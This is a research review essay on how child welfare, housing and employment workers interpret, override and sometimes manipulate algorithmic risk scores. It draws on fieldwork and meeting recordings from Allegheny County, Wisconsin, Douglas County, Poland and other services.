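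Several workers said they could use the score better if they knew what went into it. Among other changes, they asked for a list of the main factors and a way to see how the score would change without one of them.

An earlier survey, in February 2017, had given the county much more encouraging results. In it, 94 percent of screeners said they understood what the score predicted and how they should use it, and 89 percent said they understood the data sources. Judging from the percentages, there were probably about 18 respondents. Only half were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately, which is closer to attitudes in 2021. The findings may differ partly because the survey asked people to rate their own understanding, while the researchers could ask them to explain particular scores. Staff turnover and the new version of the tool may also have contributed.

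*Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection* presents Allegheny as a successful example of human-centred design. It comes from the Centre for Social Data Analytics, the university centre whose researchers led the tool's development. The county consulted its screeners and changed the model in response, but it did much less to make sure that hotline staff in 2021 knew what it had changed.

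### Pressure to agree

Some workers followed scores they thought were wrong. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the high-risk protocol. Nobody at the hotline knew whether there was an acceptable rate, but workers felt they had exceeded it in some months. One supervisor described screeners asking whether they had to assign a referral with a high score and a trivial allegation. The supervisor would help them decide, and said they had to be careful because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

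The county's documents suggest that the workers were right about this. The 2019 *Frequently-Asked Questions* from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that supervisors followed the high-risk protocol in only about 61 percent of the cases it covered, and that the department was considering "a stronger approach to achieve more concurrence". It also says that supervisors have full discretion. A supervisor who heard both messages could reasonably conclude that she was free to disagree, but not too often.

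Supervisors also felt pressure from caseworkers to close referrals. They knew that every referral they screened in became work for a caseworker, and caseworkers sometimes complained about having to investigate referrals that the supervisors had wanted to close. Supervisors found these complaints hard to answer because caseworkers never see the score. One supervisor closed a referral with a score of 13 partly to spare caseworkers the work. An agency may have good reason to investigate less when its caseworkers are overloaded, because each needless visit then takes time from a more urgent one. But if supervisors adjust for workload privately, a family's chance of being investigated depends on how busy the office is that week.

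One screener thought that following the tool alone would require at least 50 percent more caseworkers. That depends on what "following" means, because most scores come with no recommendation. Cheng and colleagues tested a simple rule on referrals from 2016 to 2018, screening in every child with a score of 15 or more. By their counts, this would have sent about 7 percent more children for investigation than staff did. But they chose 15 partly because it gave a similar overall rate, and a lower cut-off would have sent more.

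Overriding the high-risk protocol also took extra work. The supervisor had to write out her reasons, which the designers hoped would make her stop and think and would let staff report scores that looked wrong. Workers found the forms tedious and doubted that anyone used them. "The input does not feel like a two-way street," one worker said. One supervisor usually got no acknowledgement. Others received replies explaining why the score had been right, which they considered dismissive or even hostile.

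Some of those replies may have been correct. For example, a worker who blamed a high score on the number of children in the home would have needed correcting. Staff feedback had also already changed the tool. The county had added allegation types, and it had dropped the prediction of repeat referrals partly because screeners did not think the calls it ranked highest were worth investigating. But workers seem to have heard much more about their own errors than about the model's. Explaining why the score was high also does not answer a supervisor who has reported that the father moved out, since the model may never have had that information.

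Some workers stopped sending feedback. They also said they now discussed the tool's flaws with one another less and disagreed with it less often, partly because they had grown used to it and partly because they no longer expected disagreement to change anything. An analyst who saw agreement rising in the county's records might mistake this for growing trust. When workers are discouraged from explaining their overrides carefully, the agency also loses the written reasons it would need to check them.

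The county's 2024 review of the research repeats the complaints about pressure and feedback without disputing them. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services lists as future tasks a training module for new staff and tailored feedback on when overrides improve or worsen decisions. If that feedback covers only the overrides that turned out badly, staff are likely to have the same complaints about it.

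### Danger now and removal within two years

Even a worker who fully understood the model might not have found its prediction useful, because screeners and supervisors mostly asked whether a child was safe now. They used "safety" when talking about present danger and "risk" for the chance of later harm. A dirty home, for example, was a risk but not an impending danger. One screener said that the predicted chance of removal within two years sometimes had "very little to do with immediate safety".

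The county chose the longer period on purpose. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services argues that staff had concentrated almost entirely on the current allegation, and that a forecast would add what they tended to miss. A tool that assessed the allegation would add little, since a screener can do that herself. Some workers accepted this in principle but were unsure what to do when the score conflicted with their own judgement of the allegation. Nobody had told them how much a high risk of removal next year should count against a minor allegation today. Others thought long-term risk was not a proper reason to investigate at all.

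Truancy was the hardest case. One supervisor objected that teenagers reported only for missing school could get high scores because of their families' history with public services. The county acknowledges this and gives it as one reason staff so often override the high-risk protocol. But it argues that these teenagers really are in danger, citing hospital records. Under the first version of the tool, 0.65 percent of children with a removal score of 20 had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03 percent of those with a score of 1.

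The results for version 2 are similar but less clear. The odds of a later hospital visit for an injury caused by abuse were 1.46 times as high after a high-risk referral as after other referrals. As a check, the developers looked at cancer, which a good measure of maltreatment should not predict. Across all children, the link with cancer was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Among children who were not Black, however, the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68, slightly higher than the 1.60 for abusive injuries. For these children, some of the link with injuries may reflect poor health or greater use of the hospital rather than danger at home.

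The county and the supervisor may disagree less than it seems. After defending the scores, the county suggests finding a way to move these teenagers out of child protection and into services that suit them better. In doing so, it concedes that a child can be at high risk and still not need an investigation. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar case, in which a judge had asked the agency to look into the family of a child who was already in custody. The tool gave a score of 20. The screener had expected a high score, given the family's many referrals and more than fifty uses of behavioural health services, but wanted to close the referral because an investigation would not help a child who was locked up.

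A screener also objected that the agency's own involvement increases the risk of removal, since only the agency can remove a child. The county answers that a judge makes the final decision, with lawyers representing the parents, the child and the county. This is a real safeguard, but caseworkers still decide which families the judge hears about. The objection matters if caseworkers watch families with long histories more closely and so seek removal at a lower level of danger. The model would then learn to give those families high scores partly because the agency already knew them. If an investigation instead made removal more likely by the same proportion for every family, the ranking would stay the same and the objection would matter little.

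The same screener had heard that the tool was supposed to find families who would otherwise "slip through the cracks", but in the screener's experience it kept picking out families the agency already investigated whenever someone reported them.

### What workers said and what they did

Most workers said the score played a minor part in their decisions. One hated it and thought it should have no role. Another often agreed with it, but claimed never to have changed a recommendation because of it.

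The observations give reason to doubt such claims. A third screener also said the score had never changed a recommendation. Then, as a researcher watched, this screener was about to recommend closing a referral, saw a high score and recommended an investigation instead. "I have to recommend it," the screener explained, although the score was too low to trigger the high-risk protocol.

This is a rare direct observation of reliance, because the researcher learned what the screener intended both before and after seeing the score. The screener showed little sign of trusting the score, citing an obligation rather than a belief that the child was in danger. The screener may have misunderstood the protocol or felt bound by high scores in general. The researcher's presence could also have made the screener more careful to follow the rules. One switch among seven scored recommendations cannot show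 how often this happens, but it does show that interviews alone can underestimate how much a score influences people who dislike it.

Others relied on the score willingly. All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners said it helped when they were unsure. One supervisor described feeling confident about assigning "something iffy" after seeing a high score. A screener found the score a useful check on personal bias, particularly in reports of dirty homes, where it was hard to tell a danger to the child from a difference in standards. Another thought decisions had become more consistent since the county introduced the tool.

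Using the score for close calls makes sense. If a worker already thinks a child is clearly safe or in serious danger, even an extreme score should rarely change her decision. When she is undecided, a modest amount of information can settle it. One screener also relied on the score more when in a hurry, which is riskier. The score can stand in for records she has no time to read, but a rushed screener is also less likely to ask the caller a question that would reveal what the records lack.

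Workers got the least help from scores of about 10 to 14, which they generally disregarded. One screener recalled supervisors swearing about the "yellow reports", named for the colour of the middle of the scale. Staff wanted the tool to explain these scores, and the researchers saw the scores as a missed opportunity. But a middle score mostly means that the family's records look ordinary for a hotline referral, so a worker who was undecided before seeing it has good reason to stay undecided. Eiermann and colleagues found the same habit in Colorado, where caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in between.

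## Fieldwork in other agencies: simpler tools and other services

Allegheny's screeners had to guess which factors their tool used. If this were the main reason they distrusted it, workers elsewhere should complain less about a form that shows them every question. A child welfare agency in Wisconsin uses several such forms.

*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) describes eight months of fieldwork at the agency, from August 2019 to March 2020. The agency works under contract to the state and serves about 900 families and 1,300 children in a large city. It takes on families after state investigators confirm abuse or neglect, so its staff deal with foster homes and services rather than hotline calls. One researcher sat in on 15 planning meetings, which take place in the first 45 days of a case. He also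 attended 40 permanency consultations, where staff discuss how to return a child home or find the child adoptive parents or a guardian. He then interviewed 20 staff.

Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, extend the observation to two years and 80 meetings, but their 20 interviewees appear to be the same people. Only two were case managers, the staff who visit families, because the researchers wanted experienced staff and most case managers leave within two years. The interviews therefore mostly record what supervisors and consultants thought of the tools, and what they said case managers did with them.

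The agency used four tools, all of which depend on answers that staff enter:

| Tool | What staff enter | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) | 104 items about a child | Recommended services, level of foster home, foster parents' pay |
| Anti Sex-Trafficking tool (AST) | Warning signs in foster children over ten | Compulsory referral to a specialist team if there are enough signs |
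| Legal Permanency Status (LPS) | A rating of the child's placement and the obstacles to a permanent home | A record for tracking performance |
| Seven Essential Ingredients (7ei) | Scores for seven topics, such as the child's relationships and the effects of trauma | A plan that the team works out in discussion |

The state requires CANS, AST and LPS. The agency developed 7ei itself.

### Entering answers to get a result

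CANS began as a way for professionals to share a description of a child's needs. A worker completes it within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new home, and again every six months. She rates the child's behaviour over the past 30 days, and the software calculates what the state will pay the foster parents, with higher pay for greater needs. Seventeen of the 20 interviewees knew CANS as the "rate-setting tool".

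Eighteen interviewees acknowledged that caseworkers changed their answers to raise foster parents' pay. If the foster parents objected to the software's rate, the caseworker raised the child's scores until the rate went up. New staff learned this from experienced colleagues.

Interviewees gave several reasons. The basic rate was low, and good foster homes were scarce. Some foster parents had given notice because they could not afford to keep a child, and another move could harm the child. The formula also cut the pay of foster parents whose care had helped a child improve. But supervisors also described less sympathetic cases, such as foster parents who had received $1,500 for one child and demanded the same for the next, regardless of that child's needs.

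Staff could legitimately request an exceptional payment for costs such as transport to therapy, but changing the scores was easier. A request took extra time and needed a supervisor's approval, and the agency judged caseworkers partly on whether they submitted CANS on time.

Workers also changed scores for reasons unrelated to a foster parent's demands. One child became severely depressed every year around the winter holidays, and a foster parent had to give up work to provide care. CANS covers only the past 30 days, so staff raised the scores before the holidays. They were probably right about what the child would need, but they had to misreport the child's current condition to get it.

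In other cases, CANS recommended a residential centre that had no space. Staff then altered the scores to match a group home or foster home that had space but was not equipped for the child's needs. Because the child's recorded needs now matched the home, these changes hid the shortage of suitable places rather than correcting a mistake in the assessment.

Because CANS also recommends services, raising a child's score to increase foster parents' pay can lead to unnecessary therapy. One case manager described a child in therapy who, when asked why he was so sad, replied, "I'm not sad." Staff also use changes in the scores to judge whether a child is recovering, but those changes are a poor measure of recovery if the scores were raised to keep a foster home open. A model trained on these records would be learning from scores that partly reflect negotiations over pay.

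Eight interviewees did not consider the practice unethical or unsound. A programme director said that staff interpret all policy to make it work for people, and that if this was gaming the algorithm, "we are gaming all policy". Saxena and Guha call the practice repair work, the extra labour of making a faulty system usable. The term fits the worker who prepares for a child's winter depression better than the one who gives in to a foster parent who wants a standard rate.

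Incentives can also push scores down. Saxena and Guha cite an earlier study in which clinical therapists found more needs with CANS than caseworkers did. The therapists had more medical training, but they were also paid to treat the needs they found, while caseworkers had to arrange another service for each need.

### Distrusting a form that everyone can read

Saxena and colleagues found that staff distrusted tools that missed important context, a theme that came up in 14 of the 20 interviews, 10 of the 15 planning meetings and 30 of the 40 permanency consultations. These figures count conversations rather than workers or decisions, and they overlap because the interviewees regularly attended the meetings. Some other percentages in the paper do not match the counts beside them (it gives 80 percent as 18 of 20, for example), so small differences between its figures mean little.

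The anti-trafficking tool shows that workers can understand a rule completely and still object to it. Staff must refer a child to the specialist team if they tick three "at-risk" signs, or one sign in a more serious category. A supervisor described a 12-year-old boy whose behaviour staff attributed to past sexual trauma. He met several of the criteria, so they reported him, although they had known him for years and the referral "felt very odd". A referral also gives the child a new case manager, which can end a trusting relationship.

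Thirteen interviewees still found the tool useful because it drew their attention to signs they had not considered, such as unexplained money or electronics. They objected mainly to the automatic referral. The specialist team also complained that it was receiving many cases that did not need its expertise. But knowing a child well can lead staff to explain away a real warning. The researchers did not find out which referred children were being trafficked, so they could not measure how often staff were right.

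Opacity therefore cannot be the only cause of distrust. A worker filling in CANS can see that it has no place for a depression that returns every winter, but she has no honest way to record it. CANS was not completely transparent, though. Seventeen interviewees did not at first recognise it as an algorithm, and most could not say who in the agency was responsible for it.

Saxena and Guha go further and argue that the transparency of CANS encouraged manipulation and reduced trust. But they did not compare this agency with one that hid the questions, and money is a more direct explanation, since workers had a reason to raise the scores only because pay depended on them.

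The agency's own tool, 7ei, supports the explanation that people manipulate scores when money depends on them. Teams scored it openly in meetings, no payment depended on it, and the researchers report no manipulation. The agency's leaders had refused to combine its seven scores into one number because they expected staff to manipulate a single measure. Seventeen interviewees liked how it helped teams come up with ideas. They trusted it even though the agency taught the definitions and scoring criteria to only one member of each team, so the others could concentrate on the discussion.

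The comparison is still imperfect because the agency supported 7ei with training, specialist supervision and time in meetings. Staff also believed that the tool improved children's outcomes and often mentioned an independent study as evidence. When the researchers asked for the study, only the programme director could find it.

Leaving the decision to staff was not enough to make a tool useful. LPS makes no prediction, but in 35 of the 40 consultations the team left it until the end and completed it as a formality. Its questions covered obstacles that staff often could not remove, because judges and district attorneys controlled the next step. A placement could also be rated "good" once the court had set a hearing date, even if a permanent home was still years away.

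Saxena and colleagues use these cases to develop a framework called ADMAPS (Algorithmic Decision-Making Adapted for the Public Sector). It divides the use of a tool into three parts, each with three items:

- **Human discretion:** professional expertise, value judgements and rules of thumb.
- **Bureaucratic processes:** resources, administration and training, and laws and policies.
- **Algorithmic decision-making:** the data, the kind of support the tool gives, and the uncertainty of the result.

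For each tool, the researchers counted how many interviewees described a good or bad effect on each item in the framework. Eight of the 20 said CANS had a good effect on resources, because it gave the state a way to allocate money, and 14 said it had a bad effect, because staff lacked the time to complete it properly. The framework is a useful checklist, because someone who studied only the software could easily miss the shortage of foster homes. But it does not show which item matters most, and its creators tested it on a single agency.

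Casenotes already contain some of the context that the tools leave out. Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare*, used software to analyse the agency's casenotes, in which workers record their conversations with families and their uncertainties about a case. They found kinds of work that the earlier fieldwork had missed, despite its months of observing meetings.

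### Scores for people who need housing

Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, studied a tool that an American county uses to rank homeless people for housing. They do not name the county, but they live there and work at universities in Pittsburgh, so it is probably Allegheny. If so, similarities to the child protection hotline may reflect how that one county manages its tools.

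The housing tool uses government records to predict three events over the next 12 months if a person remains homeless: more than four emergency room visits, a Medicaid-funded stay in a psychiatric hospital, and a jail booking. It combines these predictions into a score from 1 to 10, and a higher score gives a person a better chance of housing. The county introduced it to replace a questionnaire that included questions about selling sex and running drugs.

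The researchers interviewed four county workers who used the tool, along with staff from charities and people who had been homeless. The workers could see the score but not how the tool calculated it. One said the developers had told their supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage".

Workers worried most about people who avoid public services. One imagined a man who goes to the emergency room every week, then stops and moves into a tent. His health may be getting worse, but his records would show fewer visits. Free clinics and medical outreach teams may leave no record, and people who recently became homeless may have little history for the tool to use.

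The county's rules let workers use an alternative questionnaire when they think a score does not reflect how vulnerable a person is, but one worker said, "we're really not supposed to do that." The same worker described a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored only 3. To get him help, the worker had to submit a special request and argue his case. Supervisors at the Allegheny hotline got a similar mixed message about overrides. Kuo and colleagues relied on four people's accounts and did not observe them at work, so they could not measure how often workers used these alternatives.

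The researchers explained the tool to participants with comic strips, which had mixed effects on trust. One county worker felt better able to be open with applicants about their scores. A charity worker came away with a much better understanding of the tool and "great concern" about its validity, so explaining a score can also give people better reasons to distrust it.

Workers also find ways around housing scores based on questionnaires. *Street-Level Realities of Data Practices in Homeless Services Provision* is an interview study of how one such tool is used. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report in *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* that workers in that study sometimes reassessed a client whose score seemed wrong, to justify matching the client with a particular service. As with CANS, the final score could then reflect a decision the worker had already made.

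Moon and colleagues interviewed 31 staff in Toronto and observed 21 of them for about 60 hours. Toronto uses its own assessment, rather than a common risk score, to identify what support people need. Staff could read and update the shared records, but clients were often unwilling to answer personal questions. Workers relied on rules of thumb and added information as clients shared more. A record from a first conversation may therefore reflect a client's trust in the worker more than the client's needs, which is a problem for any model trained on it.

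Staff at a large Calgary shelter were reluctant to hand decisions over to data even though no algorithm gave them a score, so their reluctance cannot have come from a hidden formula. Masrani, Messier and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services*, spent 18 months working with the shelter's committee that reviews bans on clients who have endangered others. Together they designed a screen for searching the shelter's records, which the committee used for a year. A long ban can leave someone outside in dangerous cold, and committee members did not want to hand that decision over to the records.

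### Sorting the unemployed in Poland

European employment offices use scores to decide how much help a jobseeker gets. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) cites comparative studies reporting that algorithms predict long-term unemployment more accurately than caseworkers do, though German offices still rely on caseworkers.

Poland's tool sorted unemployed people into three profiles. Frontline staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the tool gave each piece of information between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and rights. Staff had to fit people's circumstances into fixed answers. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reports that the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. A person with two connected problems, such as illness and caring for a relative, would have to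 choose one.

The tool put 65 percent of people in the second profile and 33 percent in the third, which excluded them from most employment programmes. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that they could not appeal and that the government did not publish how the tool worked. HIIG describes confusion among both clerks and the unemployed. The clerks had to deliver a result with serious consequences, but they could not tell from the questions how the answers produced it.

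*How context matters* (2025) argues that research on how staff oversee such systems has focused too much on the limits of human thinking. Its study of the Polish tool identifies four other influences: policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology itself. The Wisconsin findings fit this view, because the caseworkers who changed CANS scores understood the result well and were responding to low pay and a shortage of homes.

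### How the service shapes the response

Workers in Wisconsin and in the housing services knew facts that a tool left out, and their responses depended on their options. Those who entered the answers themselves could change them, while those whose tool took answers from a database had to request another assessment or argue for an exception. When the anti-trafficking tool required a referral, staff who disagreed made it anyway. An agency that counts only formal overrides would miss the changed answers.

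The harm from missing records depends on the service. At a child protection hotline, a family with few records tends to get a low score and may go uninvestigated. In housing, missing records can lower an applicant's score and keep them on the street. Foster parents and housing applicants gain from high scores, while a parent reported to a hotline has reason to want a low one, so a worker who wants to help the person in front of her will be tempted to raise scores in some services and lower them in others.

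## Recorded meetings: what teams in Douglas County said about scores

Teams in Douglas County could ignore a score they disagreed with. The score did not set anyone's pay or trigger a default decision. The county's morning meetings are therefore a good place to see how much workers use a score when almost nothing requires them to.

Eiermann and colleagues studied transcripts of these meetings. The county videotaped 52 meetings but did not properly save 11 of the recordings. The remaining 41 cover 207 referrals. The county introduced the tool in a year-long randomised trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*, and the taping began soon afterwards. Each morning, an administrator used an online randomiser to decide which teams could open the score.

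Eiermann and colleagues do not report how many referrals had a score. They say only that a "subset" went to teams with access, but their regression of decisions on scores allows a rough estimate. In a simple logistic regression, the standard error is about 1 / √(n × p(1 − p) × v), where n is the number of referrals, p the share screened in and v the variance of the scores. If scores were spread evenly from 1 to 20 and teams screened in two thirds of referrals, the reported error of 0.04 implies about 85 scored referrals. Because of rounding in the reported error alone, the number could be anywhere from about 65 to 110. Some referrals had no score even when a team had access, because the tool ran at the close of business and missed calls after 5 pm.

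All the team members had attended a three-hour training session, much of it about policy rather than statistics. Usually one person in the room could explain what a score meant, but others admitted they had not read the training materials or did not know which records the tool used.

Teams first read the family's history, then the new report, and then discussed what to do. Those with access to the score opened it only after this discussion. The average referral took 12 minutes. Reading the history and report and having the first discussion took a little over 10, which left less than two minutes for everything else, including the score.

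### Scores that agreed and scores in the middle

When a score matched a team's decision, the team noted the match and moved on. Workers said that a low score after a decision to close "makes sense" or "sounds about right". Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which a worker questioned a score that agreed with the team.

Scores in the middle annoyed workers. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another said such scores were useless. When another team could not decide whether the evidence justified an investigation, they opened the score and found an 8. Someone said this was "probably about how we're feeling".

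But in Douglas County, an 8 means that a child has a less than 5 percent chance of being removed, not roughly even odds. A chart next to the score showed the percentages, but the teams discussed only the score. If the county had told them to treat anything below, say, 17 percent as a reason to close, the 8 would have been a fairly clear signal about the risk of removal. They still would have learned nothing from it about the new allegation, which may have been what they were unsure about.

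Eiermann and colleagues suggest two reasons why nobody used the percentages. The score was the most prominent thing on the screen, and the percentages differ only moderately in the middle of the scale, so they may not have seemed worth discussing. Both could be true. A worker learns little from the difference between a 10 and a 12, but reading an 8 as "medium" is a misunderstanding of the scale.

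Screeners in Allegheny County also disregarded middle scores, but their software encouraged them to. Cheng and colleagues describe a display that labels scores of 1 to 9 as low, 10 to 14 as medium and 15 to 20 as high. Douglas teams ignored middle scores even though they saw only a dial with no recommendation, so the Allegheny labels cannot be the only cause of the habit. The labels may affect which scores people consider middling. One Douglas team found a score of 8 uninformative. The Allegheny display would have labeled that score low, and one screener there considered even an 11 low.

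### Explaining away a score

Teams talked most about scores that surprised them. Like the screeners in Allegheny, they sometimes guessed a score before opening it. One worker first guessed 8 for a referral that scored 15, then asked whether the family had much history, heard that it was "not too bad" and decided to "stick with 8".

The worker treated the surprise as a fault in the score, as teams usually did. They gave reasons why the tool might be wrong and seldom reconsidered their own decision. Vaithianathan and colleagues published a summary of the model's predictors, so some of these reasons can be checked against what the tool could have used.

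Many workers thought the score gave too much weight to the past. In one case, a child had been injured in an altercation with their mother. The parents had several criminal justice records, and a worker speculated that without the priors the score "would be a 1". The worker was right that the Douglas model did not account for the injury, but it does not use parents' criminal records either. The teams read court records themselves and seem to have assumed that the model used them too.

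Another worker thought a score was low because the family's only record was a drink-driving charge, while the real worry was that a recent divorce might have set off a parent's drinking. The tool could not have used the charge either, but the worker was right that a score built from old records cannot reflect a recent crisis.

A different team closed a referral with a score of 19 because the earlier concerns "are from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. The age of the concerns is a weak reason to discount the score, because the model counts referrals separately over the past 3, 6, 12 and 24 months and can therefore give less weight to older ones. The earlier investigation is a better reason, because the summary of predictors lists whether staff screened a referral in but not what the investigator concluded. An Allegheny screener made the same complaint to Cheng and colleagues.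 The agency had just found that a family was managing, then an anonymous caller repeated the old allegation and the score was high again.

Workers also suspected that the tool gave too much weight to particular facts, especially alcohol, sexual abuse and young children. One report alleged that the parents abused alcohol but said they had been sober for two weeks. The team thought the score was too high, "probably because of the alcohol". The drinking alleged in this report could not have raised the score, but an earlier referral about drinking might have, since the model counts past referrals by type.

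The teams' best explanations of scores relied on contextual knowledge. One team thought old allegations against a biological parent had inflated a score, although the child did not stay overnight with that parent and lived part of the time with a step-parent. The model uses the histories of the people named in a referral, but it has no information about where the child sleeps. Teams also knew which services a family could use and how much to trust a caller. They tended to believe nurses and police officers, and were more doubtful of adults going through a divorce.

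Four times, a team justified closing a referral by noting that the family already had a social worker or that a parent had been referred to a substance abuse counsellor. This is a good reason to close a referral, but it does not show that the score is wrong. The model has ten predictors for open court and child welfare cases, so the score may already reflect the family's current involvement. Colorado's rules allow a worker to address a new concern within an open assessment, so a second investigation might achieve little even if the child's risk is as high as the score suggests.

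Another team closed a neglect referral that scored 19. A worker pointed out that the boy was not malnourished, had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces", and eventually got home from school. These facts are relevant to whether the report described neglect, but they do little to explain the score, because the tool would have given a 19 regardless of what the caller said about soap.

The teams were therefore often right that the tool had missed something, but their explanations of what had produced the score were less reliable. In Allegheny, six screeners and three supervisors similarly told Cheng and colleagues that the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services and too low if they had little. In both counties, workers used their general idea that history drives the score to explain individual scores they could not inspect.

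### Two changed decisions

Eiermann and colleagues found only two referrals in which a high score changed the team's decision. In the first, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. The score was 16, and one worker then urged the others to reconsider because the child had lacerations. Scratching could have caused them, but nobody could rule out abuse. The score led the team to take their own doubts more seriously, though it contained no information about the lacerations.

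The second referral alleged sexual abuse. The team had decided to close it because the child already had another open referral, but the score was 20. A worker said, "I don't feel comfortable", and wanted somebody to talk to the family. The team messaged the colleagues handling the open referral about the new concerns and proposed combining the two into one investigation. A record of only whether staff opened a separate investigation could easily omit this change.

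These cases complicate the finding that workers pay attention to extreme scores. A score of 16, which is high but not extreme, changed a decision, while two scores of 19 did not. Teams noticed extreme scores and welcomed those that agreed with their own view, but when an extreme score disagreed, they usually offered an explanation for the difference. One worker said, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think."

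Both changes were towards investigating. Eiermann and colleagues see this as a sign of caution, since a worker may fear missing an abused child more than ordering a needless visit. They cite the larger trial in support, but the two cases alone are very weak evidence, because two changes would go the same way half the time if either direction were equally likely. Evidence from other counties is mixed. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found that scores mainly affected decisions about the children at highest risk, while Haim and Vaithianathan found effects only on low-risk referrals.

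### What the regression can and cannot show

Eiermann and colleagues reasoned that if teams kept to their first decisions, those decisions should not be clearly associated with the scores. In a logistic regression, the coefficient was −0.02 per point (standard error 0.04). They took the lack of a significant association as confirmation that scores rarely led workers to reconsider.

The estimate is too imprecise to confirm much. An approximate 95 percent interval is

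−0.02 ± 1.96 × 0.04, or about −0.10 to 0.06 per point

Scores run from 1 to 20. Across those 19 points, the interval corresponds to an odds ratio between e^(−1.87), about 0.15, and e^(1.11), about 3. The odds of an investigation at a score of 20 could therefore be anywhere from less than a sixth of the odds at a score of 1 to about three times those odds.

Vaithianathan and colleagues found that, before the county had the tool, staff screened in 46 percent of the children who would have scored 1 and just under 60 percent of those who would have scored 20. If the recorded teams also investigated 46 percent of referrals scoring 1, the regression's interval is consistent with a rate anywhere from 12 to 72 percent for referrals scoring 20. That is too wide to show whether the teams' decisions matched the scores more closely than the decisions of staff who had never seen a score.

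Even a precise estimate would not have measured the score's influence, because the teams had already read much of the history that the model uses.

A weak association between scores and decisions would not prove that teams ignored the scores. *Better Together?* points out that people may have information the algorithm lacks and may care about more than accuracy. Suppose a team investigates a referral scoring 3 because of a fresh injury and closes one scoring 19 because a social worker is already visiting the family. These decisions would show little association with the scores, even if the team had given each score proper weight. The hotline also sends emergencies straight to investigators and closes some reports that do not meet the conditions for an assessment, so the teams see fewer of the clear cases in which a score and a decision would be most likely to agree.

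Teams changed two decisions after seeing the score, or roughly 2 percent if about 85 referrals had scores. This is better evidence of how little they relied on the score, because it comes from comparing what the same people wanted before and after seeing it. The rate must be higher among referrals where the score and the team disagreed, but Eiermann and colleagues do not report how many of those there were.

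### Disagreement without resistance

Workers may not oppose a tool even if it rarely changes their minds. Eiermann and colleagues looked for the kinds of resistance that researchers have described in police departments and courts, such as delaying the use of scores or discouraging colleagues from using them, and found none. Teams opened the score when they were supposed to, and even speculated about what the score would have been for after-hours referrals that didn't have one. They objected to particular families' scores, but nobody seemed to see the tool as a threat to their professional authority.

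Eiermann and colleagues suggest that it may have been too early for resistance to develop, or that caseworkers, who often leave after a short time, have a weaker position to defend than judges do. A simpler explanation is that Douglas teams had little to resist, because they could disagree with a score by leaving their decision unchanged, without the written reasons and monitoring that came with an override in Allegheny.

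Teams did face some pressure, however. One team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision to close a referral "because of the score". A second supervisor had to review any decision to close a referral about a child under six, and managers planned their own check of high scores. The transcripts cover only the meetings, so they would not show any decision that a manager changed afterwards.

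### Sound judgement or confirmation bias

When a team accepts scores that match its own judgment and finds fault with those that don't, it looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it supports what one already believes. But a busy team also has good reason to save its time for the scores that don't match, because checking one that does will rarely change the decision.

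It matters whether a team applies the same doubts to scores it agrees with as to scores it disagrees with. When one referral scored 1, workers who had expected a higher score explained it by saying "there's probably no history". They were right that a family with few records tends to score low. The same doubt applies when a team has already decided to close a referral and then sees a 1. The decision may still be correct, but the score supports it less than it seems to. No team in the transcripts made this point about a score it agreed with. Workers who treat every score they agree with as support and every other score as the tool's mistake will become more confident without becoming more accurate.

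At a score of 20, the odds of removal are 0.54, and the five-to-one rule used earlier calls for an investigation when the odds are above 0.2. To justify closing the referral because the risk is lower than it looks, a team would need new facts that cut the odds by a factor of 2.7. Learning that the child no longer lives with the parent whose record raised the score might be enough, but two weeks of sobriety probably would not be. A team that closes a referral because the allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of neglect does not have to pass this test, since it isn't disputing the risk.

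The transcripts contain both sound judgement and bias, sometimes in the same discussion. The teams knew relevant facts about custody arrangements and open cases. But workers also attributed scores to criminal records and current allegations that the model did not use, and these explanations let them dismiss a score without learning anything from it.

A team that sees the score last already has a decision to defend. The county had anticipated this problem, since one argument for showing the score first was that it might reduce confirmation bias. Vaithianathan and colleagues report feedback from staff who tried both orders, but they do not report a comparison of the decisions.

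Practice sessions before the launch had gone differently. Staff made a decision on each old referral, then saw the score and discussed whether to change their minds. They strongly agreed that the scores helped them look beyond the allegation and think more critically. They also learned what had happened to each family in the following months, which the recorded teams could not know. This feedback may make a surprising score persuasive, but people may also be more open-minded when their decisions won't affect a real family.

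### What recordings add to interviews

Interviews may give a more favorable picture of a tool than recorded meetings do. For *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 caseworkers, supervisors and leaders in two counties where teams also discussed scores. Staff, especially supervisors, saw the tool as a compelling source of extra information and accountability, but they complained that it did not fit the content of referrals or the legal requirements. The Douglas transcripts do not contradict this, since a score can make a team explain its decision without changing it. But someone who heard only the interviews might expect scores to change decisions more often than they did in the recorded meetings.

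Recordings also capture mistakes that workers could not report because they did not know they were making them. A worker who wrongly believes that the tool uses criminal records will not report the error in an interview. But recordings capture only what people say aloud. A researcher in Allegheny could ask a screener why a high score had changed a recommendation, but nobody could ask a Douglas worker who said nothing about a 19 whether it had made them read the next report more carefully.

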